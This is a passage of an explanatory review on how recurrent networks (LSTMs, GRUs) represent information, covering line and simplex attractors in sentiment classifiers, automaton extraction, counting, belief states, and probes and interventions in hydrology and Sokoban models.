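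Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the Yelp-trained LSTM's hidden states over 1,000 test reviews, even though the network looks very complicated unit by unit. An untrained LSTM's states spread over many more directions. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve, with positive predictions at one end and negative predictions at the other. "Amazing" pushed the state towards the positive end, "horrible" pushed it towards the negative end, and neutral words hardly moved it.

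For a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the time constant

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

gives the number of words after which about 37% of a disturbance remains. Near the curve, the slowest direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, the next two had about 100, and the others forgot faster. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. The slowest direction therefore still holds about 84% of the first word's effect at the end of such a review, and a direction with a time constant of 100 holds about 17%.

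A word's immediate push and its lasting effect can point in different directions. Suppose that near the curve a network with two units has

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

At each step, the first unit keeps its value and adds half of the second unit's, while the second unit loses half of its value. The table shows two words with different pushes.

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
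| Immediate push | (0, 0.2) | (0.2, −0.2) |
| One step later | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) |
| Two steps later | (0.15, 0.05) | (0.05, −0.05) |
| Much later | (0.2, 0) | (0, 0) |

Right after each word, the first unit shows a strong effect from B and none from A, but only A has a lasting effect. The dot product of the push with $(1, 1)$, the left eigenvector of $J$, gives the amount that the network retains, and the network stores this amount along $(1, 0)$, the right eigenvector.

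Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated the left and right eigenvectors for the slowest direction at each fixed point. All along the curve, the amount remembered from each word was positive for praise, negative for complaint and close to zero for neutral words. This amount was stored along the curve, which lined up with the output weights. Almost all the networks thus kept a running balance of positive and negative words. The plain recurrent network trained on Yelp learned a different solution, with an unstable oscillation.

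The weights determine the curve and the pushes, so both are the same for every review and remain after a reset. Only the position along the curve holds information about the current review.

### How well does the simple account predict the network?

To test the linear approximation, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used it to predict the LSTM's next state from its current state and the next word. The error was about 10% of the size of the new state. The paper does not compare this with predicting no change, which might also do fairly well because neutral words barely move the state.

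Over many steps, the errors in the linear approximation add up and the predicted path diverges from the real one. A classifier that ran only on this approximation was much less accurate than the LSTM. Yet a linear network trained from scratch on the same task scored only about 3% below the LSTM. A linear mechanism is therefore good enough for most of the task, and the classifier's lower accuracy comes from approximating a nonlinear system with linear pieces.

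The task requires little more than counting. A bag-of-words model, which adds up one learned weight for each word and ignores word order, was right on 93.4% of Yelp reviews, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM. On IMDB it beat the LSTM, 88.5% to 86.9%. The running balance explains what the two models have in common, but not the LSTM's small advantage on Yelp, which must come from something that depends on word order.

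### What "not" does to the next word

In "not good", the word "good" should move the hidden state towards the negative end. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for the mechanism behind such context effects, mainly in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words in the test reviews lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 points, close to the accuracy of a bag-of-words model.

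The first experiment used an invented language in which "extremely" doubles the value of the next word and "not" reverses the values of the next four. In a GRU trained on this language, "good" and "bad" moved the state along a line attractor, while "not" and "extremely" moved it off the line, where the same word changes the state differently. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four after "not", matching the number of words each modifier was supposed to affect.

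For real reviews, they measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to the words that followed. Many of the words with the largest effects were obvious modifiers, such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but the list also included "two" and "poisoning". After "not" or "extremely", the state returned to the line over five to ten words. Nearly all the displacements lay in one plane, with negations on one side and intensifiers on the other.

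A formula with one off-line coordinate $m$ captures the idea:

$$\text{push on the prediction} = v + m\,a$$

Here $v$ is the word's normal contribution and $a$ is how strongly the modifier changes it. As an invented example, let "good" have $v = 1$ and $a = -2$, and let "not" set $m$ to 1. Right after "not", "good" contributes $1 - 2 = -1$. The slower of the two directions in the plane had an average time constant of 4.3 words, so each word multiplies $m$ by 0.79. If two neutral words stand between "not" and "good", $m$ is 0.63 and "good" contributes −0.26. With five words in between, most of the negation has worn off and "good" contributes +0.37.

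Gates make such an effect possible because what a word adds to an LSTM's cell state depends on both the word and the previous hidden state. A displaced hidden state can therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse what the next word adds.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed the off-line directions from the GRU's state at every step. "Not" and "extremely" stopped changing the effect of "awesome", but the network still counted ordinary words. Accuracy over the whole test set fell about as much as it did after shuffling. Removing random directions instead made almost no difference. This is evidence that the off-line directions are necessary and specific, which the experiments on the sentiment unit did not provide. They repeated the main measurements on an LSTM, but not the removal test, and got very similar results.

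A word's position in the review also matters. The GRU learned its starting state during training, and this state lay far from the line, in a region where words count for more, as they do after "extremely". Moving the starting state out of that region made the GRU classify 68 fewer test reviews correctly, lowering accuracy by 0.17 points. The last words of a review also count for more, because each word's effect is large at first and takes about 50 words to settle at its lasting value. Something similar may explain why a single "Wonderful" at the end of a short review misled Donnelly and Roegiest's classifier so badly, although they used a different kind of network.

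As a further check, the researchers added their findings to a bag-of-words model, in the form of modifiers whose effects fade and extra weight for the start and end of a review. This raised the model's accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%, close to the GRU's 95.84%. The result suggests that the account leaves out little of what the GRU learned about the task, although models with similar accuracy can still make different mistakes.

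### From a line to a triangle

With two classes, the network needs one number, the balance between them. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, found that networks use only two numbers for three classes. Two are enough because the softmax function at the output depends only on differences between scores. Scores of (5, 2, 2) and (6, 3, 3), for example, give identical probabilities. Subtracting the average from each score leaves (2, −1, −1) in both cases. The three numbers left after this subtraction always add up to zero, so any two determine the third.

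In general, $N$ exclusive classes require $N - 1$ numbers. The fixed points fill a *simplex*, the simplest shape with $N$ corners, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Each corner corresponds to one class. In a network that sorts news reports, "football" moves the state towards the sports corner, while most other words leave it nearly where it was. Aitken and colleagues tested up to ten classes with artificial data and found that $N - 1$ directions accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the state.

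Other kinds of labels produce other shapes.

| Task | Slow directions | Shape of the attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Three news topics | 2 | triangle |
| Four news topics | 3 | tetrahedron |
| Ratings from one to five stars | 2 | flat sheet |
| Two emotions, each present or absent | 2 | square, in an artificial version |

Star ratings have five classes, but the network needs only two directions rather than four to represent them, because the classes are ordered. The two directions correspond roughly to how favourable a word is and how intense it is. Several mild complaints therefore do not add up to one "horrible", and "okay" counts as evidence for three stars. With two independent emotions, the network has to track both the total amount of evidence and the balance between the emotions, because both matter.

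Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of these dimensions without looking at a network. They counted how often each word occurs in each class of the training data and calculated how many dimensions the resulting table needs. The match between this prediction and the trained networks links the motion of the state to regularities in the training text, although a strong penalty on large weights can remove some of the dimensions. Their main examples are GRUs, but they measured the slow directions for the news topics and star ratings in LSTMs, with $h$ and $c$ joined into one vector.

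### Seven intents, fewer attractors

The results of a more recent study fit the simplex less well. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained small networks to recognise what a user wants from a voice assistant, such as playing music or getting a weather forecast. Their main dataset has seven intents, so the states should fill six dimensions. With 20 units, an LSTM needed five dimensions to cover 95% of the variation, while a GRU and a plain network each needed four.

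The 95% threshold may explain part of the shortfall, since a direction with little variation can still matter. In the GRU trained on Yelp, the directions that handle "not" were not among the two with the most variation. But Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues also found a few separate stable points with saddles between them, rather than a filled simplex of fixed points. One GRU with 16 units had three stable points and four saddles, and one with 10 units had five stable points and seven saddles. They list these counts for GRUs and plain networks, but not for LSTMs.

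The final states of GRUs and LSTMs formed seven clear clusters, each lined up with the output weights for one of the seven intents. The paper suggests thinking of attractors as the centres of regions that represent intents, but a network with three stable points cannot literally have one for each intent. The clusters can probably form without their own attractors because commands such as "Play twenties on Groove Shark" are so short that the network produces its answer before the state settles. The answer would then depend more on where the words push the state than on where the state would eventually settle.

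In a second dataset, of questions about air travel, the geometry of the hidden states suggests why a network fails on some rare intents, which an accuracy score does not show. About 74% of the examples belong to a single intent. Requests for a flight number had only 12 training examples but formed a fairly distinct cluster in a GRU's final states. The output weights for this intent did not align with that cluster, and the network recognised only a quarter of such requests. Questions about meals, with six training examples, did not form a separate cluster. The states seem to contain the information needed to recognise flight-number requests, though the output layer fails to use it, while for meal questions that information seems to be missing. The test set has just eight flight-number requests and six meal questions, so this evidence is limited.

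### What the method assumes

A fixed point exists only for a particular constant input. The searches on text networks set the input to zero, whereas a real text supplies a different word at every step. This seems harmless for the sentiment networks, because the average of all word vectors was almost zero and using it as the input gave the same results. In other networks, the fixed points depend heavily on the input. For example, every value of $c$ is a fixed point if the bracket counter receives only letters, but it has no fixed points if it receives only "(", because the count goes up at each step. Sussillo and Barak also trained a network to produce waves of 51 different frequencies, each set by a constant input, and found that the fixed points that explained a wave existed only under that wave's input.

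A network that predicts text has no obvious neutral input, since every character changes what should come next. One could analyse the motion of its state separately for each character, but the account would be much less simple.

The tasks also favour simple answers. A classifier reads a whole review to produce one number or label, and nothing else about the text matters to its training. An untrained LSTM's states were spread much more widely over the same reviews, so the low dimension is not just a property of the texts. It may well be a property of the task. A language model, by contrast, has to keep track of an open quotation, the subject's number and much else at the same time. Aitken and colleagues accept that accumulating evidence cannot solve language modelling or translation, and propose only that it may be one component of the solution.

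Nor do attractors have to form lines and sheets. The three-bit network moves between eight separate memories, much as a machine switches between settings. (Whether hidden states in general correspond to those of a simpler machine, including in networks trained to imitate hidden Markov models, is the subject of the next section.)

### Units, directions and motion

Describing the knowledge as motion mostly covers the same facts as describing it in terms of units and directions. The long axis of the line attractor, for example, is a direction that represents sentiment, and a linear probe could read it. The dynamics also explain why a value along this axis lasts while values along other directions fade.

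The agreement network fits the same description. Unit 1150 helps control whether a noun changes the number units, much as the displacement after "not" controls how the next word moves the state of a sentiment network. Lakretz and colleagues found the unit's role without searching for fixed points.

The accounts can still lead to different predictions. Suppose a researcher finds a probe direction for sentiment and nudges the state along it in the middle of a review. Judging by the probe alone, a larger nudge should have a larger effect. But under the network's dynamics, only the nudge's component along the slow direction, which the left eigenvector measures, lasts to the end. In the network with two units, a probe that reads the first unit would register a push of (0.2, −0.2) as clearly positive, but almost none of the push would remain after ten words. An experimenter who wants a lasting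 change should therefore use the left eigenvector, rather than the probe, to choose the nudge.

Describing networks by their motion also partly answers Ramsey and colleagues, who found nothing in common between their two networks when they described them by weights and units. The sentiment networks had different weights and even different equations, yet nearly all of them had a line of slow points, with praise pushing the state one way and complaint the other. The line helps to explain what the networks do, but it is a shared method rather than a shared belief. A network's knowledge that "delicious" is praise lies in the push that the word gives the state, and the line is the same whether or not the network has learned this.

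## Do hidden states correspond to the states of a simpler machine?

The three-bit network of Sussillo and Barak had eight stable fixed points and jumped between them when a pulse arrived. A *finite automaton*, one of the simplest machines in computer science, works similarly. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. Some states are marked as accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after the last symbol.

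Two states are enough to check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s:

| Current state | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | yes |
| Odd | Odd | Even | no |

On 1011, the automaton moves to Odd, stays there on the 0, returns to Even and ends in Odd. It rejects the string, which has three 1s.

A recurrent network also computes its next state from the current state and the next symbol. The automaton's table corresponds to the network's weights, and its current state to $h$ and $c$. But an LSTM's state is a list of numbers with a vast range of possible values. An LSTM trained on this task would match the automaton if its states fell into two groups, where all the states in a group gave the same answer and each symbol took them all to the same next group. The artificial grammar of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues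 was also an automaton, and their network's hidden states grouped by the grammar's nodes.

### Cutting the space of states into boxes

Giles and colleagues (1992) and Omlin and Giles (1996) developed early methods for extracting an automaton from a trained recurrent network. Barez and colleagues think this work resembles current research on the internal circuits of language models.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes the 1996 method. The method divides each unit's range into equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into boxes, and treats each box as one state of the automaton. The researcher starts from the network's initial state, feeds in each possible symbol and notes which box the network lands in. The researcher then repeats this from every new box until no more appear, which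 completes the automaton's transition table.

Suppose a network with a single unit solves the even-odd task, and the unit's value is 0.2 for even and 0.8 for odd. If we divide the range from −1 to 1 into two equal intervals, both values fall into the upper one, so the extracted automaton has a single state and accepts everything. Four equal intervals would separate the values. The method cannot detect that two intervals are too few, so researchers ran it with several settings and picked the best result.

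The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of units. Two intervals per unit give 256 boxes for the eight-unit networks of the 1996 paper, but about $10^{15}$ for 50 units. When Weiss and colleagues tried the method on GRUs with 50 units or more, it did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had over 60,000 states, although the languages the networks had learned require only ten.

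### Queries and counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues let the extraction determine how finely to divide the states. They build on L\*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A *membership query* checks whether the language contains a given string. An *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a string on which the automaton fails.

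For the even-odd language, L\* first queries the empty string, 0 and 1. The language contains the first two but not the third, so the automaton needs a second state. L\* then queries 10, which gets the same answer as 1, and 11, which gets the same answer as the empty string. After these five membership queries, it can propose the two-state automaton above.

A trained network can answer membership queries, since one only has to run it on the string. Equivalence is harder, because nobody can run the network on every string. Weiss and colleagues therefore compare the proposal with a second, rough automaton made from groups of network states:

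1. Put all the network's states into one group.
2. Follow the proposal and the rough automaton in parallel through the same strings.
3. If the network's own answer on a string differs from the proposal's, return the string to L\* as a counterexample.
4. If two strings lead to the same group but to different states of the proposal, find a continuation that the proposal accepts after one string and rejects after the other. L\* always proposes the smallest automaton for its language, so such a continuation exists. The rough automaton has to treat both strings alike, so one of the two automata must be wrong.
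5. Run the network on both extended strings. If the proposal is wrong on either, return that string to L\*. If it is right on both, the group mixes states that the network treats differently, so split it.
6. Start again, and stop when the two automata agree or time runs out.

In the even-odd example, the empty string and 1 start in the same group, but the proposal puts them in different states. The network accepts the empty string and rejects 1, so the group has to be split.

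Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has classified it. The final automaton therefore never has more states than the network's behaviour requires. But the two automata can agree while both differ from the network.

Weiss and colleagues recovered the right automaton in under two seconds from each of seven GRUs trained on a standard set of small languages. They also trained 54 LSTMs and GRUs on randomly generated automata with five or ten states, and in 36 cases the extraction confirmed exactly the intended language within 30 seconds. In one case the extraction stopped too early and accepted a two-state automaton that matched the LSTM poorly.

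### Errors behind a perfect test score

One LSTM learned to accept strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, each at least once, with lower-case letters anywhere in between. It had two layers of 100 units, so its state was 400 numbers, two per unit. It made no mistakes on 20,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings.

An automaton for this language needs seven states, one for each digit reached so far (including none) and one for strings that can no longer belong to the language. After 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed an automaton for exactly this language. The extraction did not accept it, and after another 85 seconds found that the LSTM accepts "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. The LSTM also accepts "blw11" and "pgl11", but correctly rejects "dnm11" and "bzm11". This alphabet gives about 29 million five-character strings, so a test set of 2,000 can easily miss such errors.

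When time ran out after 400 seconds, the automaton had 118 states. It agreed with the LSTM on every training string and on more than 99.9% of sampled strings, but had not passed the equivalence check.

Another LSTM, trained to recognise simple email addresses, also had perfect scores on its training and test sets. Extraction quickly showed that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @. This time L\* did not produce a useful automaton. Its last automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what this LSTM learned.

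The method also beat random sampling at finding counterexamples. Given 400 seconds on an LSTM trained on balanced brackets, random sampling produced an automaton that handled brackets nested up to three deep, while the method's guided search reached a depth of eight. Each counterexample the guided search found added another level. It could have continued for as long as the LSTM handled deeper nesting, because no finite automaton handles every depth.

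### Why an LSTM can count and a GRU cannot

The simplest language of this kind is $a^n b^n$, which contains the strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. An automaton with ten states cannot accept exactly these strings. At least two of the eleven strings of 0 to 10 a's must leave it in the same state, perhaps those with three and seven. If three b's follow, the automaton must accept both strings or reject both, although only the first belongs to the language. This is the bottleneck argument again, and it works for any finite number of states.

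A machine with a counter can recognize $a^n b^n$. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) explains that an LSTM can count by adding to its cell state, like the bracket counter from the first section. With the forget and input gates at 1 and a candidate of 1 for each $a$ and −1 for each $b$, the cell state goes through 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 on "aaabbb". The network can accept the string if the count ends at zero and no $a$ came after a $b$. For $a^n b^n c^n$, a second unit counts up on $b$ and down on $c$. The gates only have to be fully open, which is easy to learn and keep stable.

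A GRU's single update gate gives old and new content weights that always add up to 1, so the GRU cannot keep all of the old value and also add to it. Its values also stay between −1 and 1, so a long count would need smaller and smaller steps. A unit could halve its value at each a if its gate stayed at exactly one half, but Weiss and colleagues note that it cannot reverse this step, so a second unit would have to count the b's. An LSTM loses the ability to count without limit if its input gate is tied to its forget gate by $i = 1 - f$.

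To see whether training produces the counter, Weiss and colleagues trained ten-unit networks on both languages. The longest test strings were somewhat longer than those used in training.

| Language and longest training strings | LSTM: test accuracy | LSTM: where errors begin | GRU: test accuracy | GRU: where errors begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n$, $n = 100$ | 100% | after $n = 256$ | 87.0% | after $n = 38$ |
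| $a^n b^n c^n$, $n = 50$ | 98.6% | after $n = 100$ | 86.9% | by $n = 9$ |

In the LSTMs, the cell states of one or two units visibly rose and fell with the count. The GRUs' activations were much harder to interpret. The LSTMs' gates were not quite fully open, so small errors built up. If a unit goes up by 0.99 at each a and down by 0.98 at each b, it ends at 1 instead of 0 after 100 of each, and the network predicts one more b. The trained LSTM made this kind of mistake on long strings.

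Strictly speaking, any network on a real computer is a finite automaton, because it stores its state in a finite number of bits. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with finite precision recognise exactly the languages that finite automata do. But a network whose state is 400 32-bit numbers could have up to $2^{12{,}800}$ states, too many for the automaton to help explain the network. Even a perfect LSTM counter would stop at about 16.8 million, where adding 1 to a 32-bit number no longer changes it. In practice, an LSTM can count well past its training lengths with the same mechanism, while a GRU has no mechanism that extends in this way.

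Counters also have limits. To recognize strings of a's and b's followed by an x and then the same letters in reverse, a machine must remember the whole first part. After 15 letters, a machine with three states and two counters can be in at most $3 \times 31^2 = 2{,}883$ different situations, because each counter lies between −15 and 15. There are 32,768 possible strings of that length, so the machine cannot tell them all apart. These limits do not explain why the agreement network failed on nested sentences. Those sentences had the same mirrored order, with the last subject's verb coming first, but they had only two subjects, and four states are enough to record whether each is singular or plural.

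### Hidden Markov models and belief states

Predicting text requires probabilities, which an accept-or-reject machine does not give. A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) moves at random between a finite number of states and emits a token with each move. Its states are called "hidden" because an observer sees only the tokens. They are not the same as an LSTM's hidden states, so "machine states" is a clearer name.

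A forum post, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, gives the example of a machine that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. The machine has three states, "zero", "one" and "random", each named after what it emits next. Someone who knows the machine gives each state a probability of 1/3 before seeing any output, and the first output they see is a 1.

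| Machine state before | Its probability | Chance of emitting 1 | Product | Machine state after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | one |
| one | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | random |
| random | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | zero |

The products add up to 1/2. Dividing each by this total gives a probability of 2/3 for "random" and 1/3 for "zero". If a second 1 follows, it can only have come from "random", so the machine is now certainly in "zero".

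Such a probability distribution over the machine states is a *belief state*. In general, the update is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\eta$ is the old belief state as a row vector, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and $T^{(x)}$ gives, for each pair of machine states, the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from the first to the second.

A belief state contains more than a prediction of the next token. The next token is 1 with probability 1/2 at the start, after "10" and after "01". But after "01" the machine must be in "random", so the token after next must be 0. In the other two cases, it could be 0 or 1.

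By the bottleneck argument, a network that predicts perfectly must be in different states for any two belief states that lead to different predictions. So we should expect its state to follow the observer's beliefs, which usually take far more values than the machine has states. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) gives an HMM with two machine states and infinitely many belief states.

### Networks that imitate a hidden Markov model

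A network that generates sequences, unlike one that predicts them, does not have to infer anything about another machine. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained plain recurrent networks to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as an HMM's output. The networks matched how often each output occurred and how often one followed another.

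Without input, every run of the network ended at the same fixed point, rather than at a separate attractor for each machine state. With noise, the state moved around a closed loop, lingering in slow regions and passing quickly between them. Each slow region corresponded to one output. When Torre and colleagues increased the number of machine states from two to five in HMMs arranged as a chain, no further slow regions appeared. The networks reproduced the finer differences through the angle between the loop and the output weights. Grouping the network's states by slow region would therefore undercount the machine states.

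The networks did not necessarily learn the wrong thing, because many different HMMs can produce exactly the same statistics. The training data therefore do not determine which machine states a network should have. The results come from plain networks driven by noise, so an LSTM that reads text might behave differently.

### Belief states in transformers and LSTMs

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for belief states in transformers trained to predict an HMM's next token. Their main example, Mess3, has three machine states and three tokens. Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one machine state. Plotting the belief states for all possible inputs gives a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

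They fitted a linear map from the transformer's final activations, vectors of 64 numbers, to the correct belief states. The mapped activations formed nearly the same fractal. The result held when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the map sent all the activations to the middle of the triangle.

In Mess3, the belief state can be worked out from the next-token probabilities, which the transformer has to compute anyway. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 only if the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The transformer still represented these states differently, though this showed only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers. Distances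 between belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between their representations, compared with 31% for differences in next-token probabilities.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the test to LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks. One of their processes, Bloch Walk, has four tokens, and no finite HMM can generate it. But the mathematics of a single quantum bit can describe an observer's beliefs about this process with two numbers, as a point on a disc. Neither the data nor the networks involve quantum physics. Another of their processes needs a more general kind of model.

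A linear map recovered the belief states from the LSTM's activations for all three processes. The angles between the recovered belief states matched the correct ones with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. The match was much worse for the belief states of a simplified model that uses only the last three tokens. Untrained networks did not show the pattern, and it became clearer during training as the LSTM's predictions improved.

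An LSTM can hold information that no finite set of machine states could capture, because its state varies continuously. It is less clear whether the LSTMs represent beliefs about the whole future. In Bloch Walk, as in Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so a network that computed only those probabilities would contain the same information. The process with 36 belief states would be a better test for LSTMs, as it was for transformers.

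### Does the network work like the machine?

An extracted automaton could give the same output as a network for every string even if the network works differently inside. L\* builds its automaton from the network's outputs, and Weiss and colleagues used the network's states only to search for counterexamples. Two networks that give the same output for every string have the same smallest automaton, even if they are organised differently.

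To find out whether a network also works like the automaton, researchers would have to change part of its state. Replacing the whole state would prove nothing, by the bottleneck argument. In an LSTM trained on the even-odd task, they could look for a direction that separates the two groups of states and flip the state along it in the middle of a string. If the LSTM works like the automaton, it should then continue as if it had read one more 1. Weiss and colleagues did not try such partial changes.

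The evidence that LSTMs really count is stronger, even though nobody ablated the counting units in these experiments. The recorded cell states move up and down with the input, the update equations explain how, and the errors on long strings are those of a slightly inaccurate counter. An ideal counter would accept 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's, but the trained LSTM gets this string wrong. The ideal counter therefore only approximates the LSTM's behaviour, but it helps to explain the mistake.

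The evidence for belief states so far covers only what can be read from the activations. The forum post acknowledges that its experiments did not test whether the transformer follows the update rule. Testing this in an LSTM would be fairly direct. One could shift the state to encode a different belief, feed in the next token, and check whether the new state encodes the belief that Bayes' rule requires. Riechers and colleagues report no such intervention.

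Measuring how far a network departs from a simpler machine is difficult in general. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) shows that it is NP-hard even to approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that a probabilistic automaton and a recurrent network assign to any string in a finite set. No known method for an NP-hard problem is fast in every case. The paper argues that the result extends to LSTMs and GRUs. Particular networks can still be easy to compare with a machine, as those trained on the small benchmark languages were. For other networks, a machine that agrees with the network on a large sample may still be wrong, and a single string on which they disagree, such as "aca11", is enough to show it.

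## Do the findings hold outside language and in newer recurrent networks?

Nearly all the networks discussed so far read text or strings of symbols. Predicting river flow is a different test, because hydrologists already know what a good predictor should keep track of, including snow and soil moisture. Snow that falls in January may not reach the river until it melts, and dry soil absorbs rain that would run off wet soil.

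### Soil moisture in a river-flow model

Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, trained one LSTM on 669 British catchments (areas of land that each drain to one point on a river). The network takes a year of daily precipitation, temperature and potential evaporation, plus 21 fixed facts about the catchment, and predicts the river's flow on the last day. Its training data contained no measurements of soil moisture or snow depth.

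Lees and colleagues then fitted linear probes to the cell state, which has 64 numbers, using one set of probe weights for all catchments. The target values came from ERA5-Land, a computer reconstruction of conditions at the land surface. As controls, they paired each catchment's cell states with another catchment's soil moisture and, separately, shifted the data by 180 days. The table gives the correlation between the probe's output and the target.

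| Soil layer | Original data | Another catchment | Shifted 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

In the first control, a probe can score above 0.7 even with the wrong catchment's states, because British catchments tend to get wet and dry out together. Only the remaining gap of about 0.15 is specific to the place. Season may explain much of what remains after the second control, because a half-year shift turns a seasonal cycle upside down and a linear probe can undo that by reversing its sign.

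For snow, the probe's median correlation was 0.84 in the 33 catchments where more than 5% of precipitation falls as snow. (The probe therefore explains about 71% of the variance, the square of the correlation, not the 84% that Lees and colleagues report.) Unit 48 rose with the winter snow and hardly changed in summer. When the researchers trained the snow probe on all 669 catchments instead, the penalty shrank every weight to zero and the probe found nothing. The LSTM was the same in both cases, so a failed probe may only mean that the property varies too little in the probe's training data.

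The linear probes followed changes in each catchment's soil moisture but missed its average level. A probe with two hidden layers did better, which Lees and colleagues take as a sign that the cell state contains the average too. But the LSTM also receives fixed facts about each catchment as input, so a flexible probe could identify the catchment from the cell state and supply an average stored in the probe's own weights. Hewitt and Liang designed their control tasks to detect this kind of memorising.

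Lees and colleagues conclude that the LSTM gets the right results for physically plausible reasons, but the correlations support a weaker claim. ERA5-Land computes soil moisture from weather data, and the LSTM also takes weather data as input, so any running total of recent rain minus evaporation would correlate with the target. One could reply that soil moisture is roughly such a total. The probe did less well on a satellite-based estimate, with a median correlation of 0.64, but the median correlation between that estimate and ERA5-Land was only 0.50.

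Lees and colleagues did not try intervening on the cell state, which would have been more informative. If the network uses its record of soil moisture, raising the cell state along the probe's direction just before a storm should raise the predicted flow.

### A plan spread over a game board

Researchers have run such interventions on LSTMs that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

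The network comes from Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. It is a convolutional LSTM, whose state is laid out like the board. Each layer has 32 units for every square, and the weights are the same at every square. Each unit's gates read the neighbouring squares, plus a summary of the whole board. The network has three layers and updates its state three times before each move:

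$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, x_t), x_t), x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the current picture of the board. Guez and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results but gives no examples of good moves. They built in neither the rules of the game nor a search procedure. The network solved 99% of the standard test levels, compared with 74% for an LSTM with three layers and three updates but no board layout.

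Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a version with 1.29 million weights. On a 10 × 10 board, its three layers carry 3 × 2 × 32 × 100 = 19,200 numbers from one move to the next.

The picture shows the whole board every time, so the network could work out each move afresh, and the bottleneck argument does not require its state to contain a plan. Guez and colleagues trained a one-layer version whose state they reset at every move, and it solved about 95% of the easy levels. They built their medium set from levels that this network had failed ten times. In Sokoban, the state can help by carrying unfinished computation over to the next move when a level needs more than fits into one move.

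In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan by training a linear probe to predict, for each square, which way the player will next push a box off it, if at all. The probe received only the 32 numbers in one layer's cell state at that square. It did far better than a probe trained on the picture of the board, and adding the eight surrounding squares hardly helped. Drawn on the board, its predictions form mostly connected routes from boxes to targets. Taufeeque and colleagues used a similar probe on $h$ and $c$ to predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

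### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the cell state at squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. The table gives success rates in percent over 200 levels of each type.

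| Layer changed | Player's route, probe | Player's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors sometimes worked too, though their success varied widely from one vector to another. Disturbing the short route can therefore be enough to make the network stop taking it. The probe's vectors still did much better in every layer.

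These levels were simple and hand-made. Taufeeque and colleagues tested interventions on standard difficult levels, moving the state just far enough for the probe's score to reach a set value. For each of four properties, they compared how well they could read it with how often changing it altered the network's moves as intended. The F1 score in the table accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

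| Property | F1 score of the probe | Interventions that worked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 |
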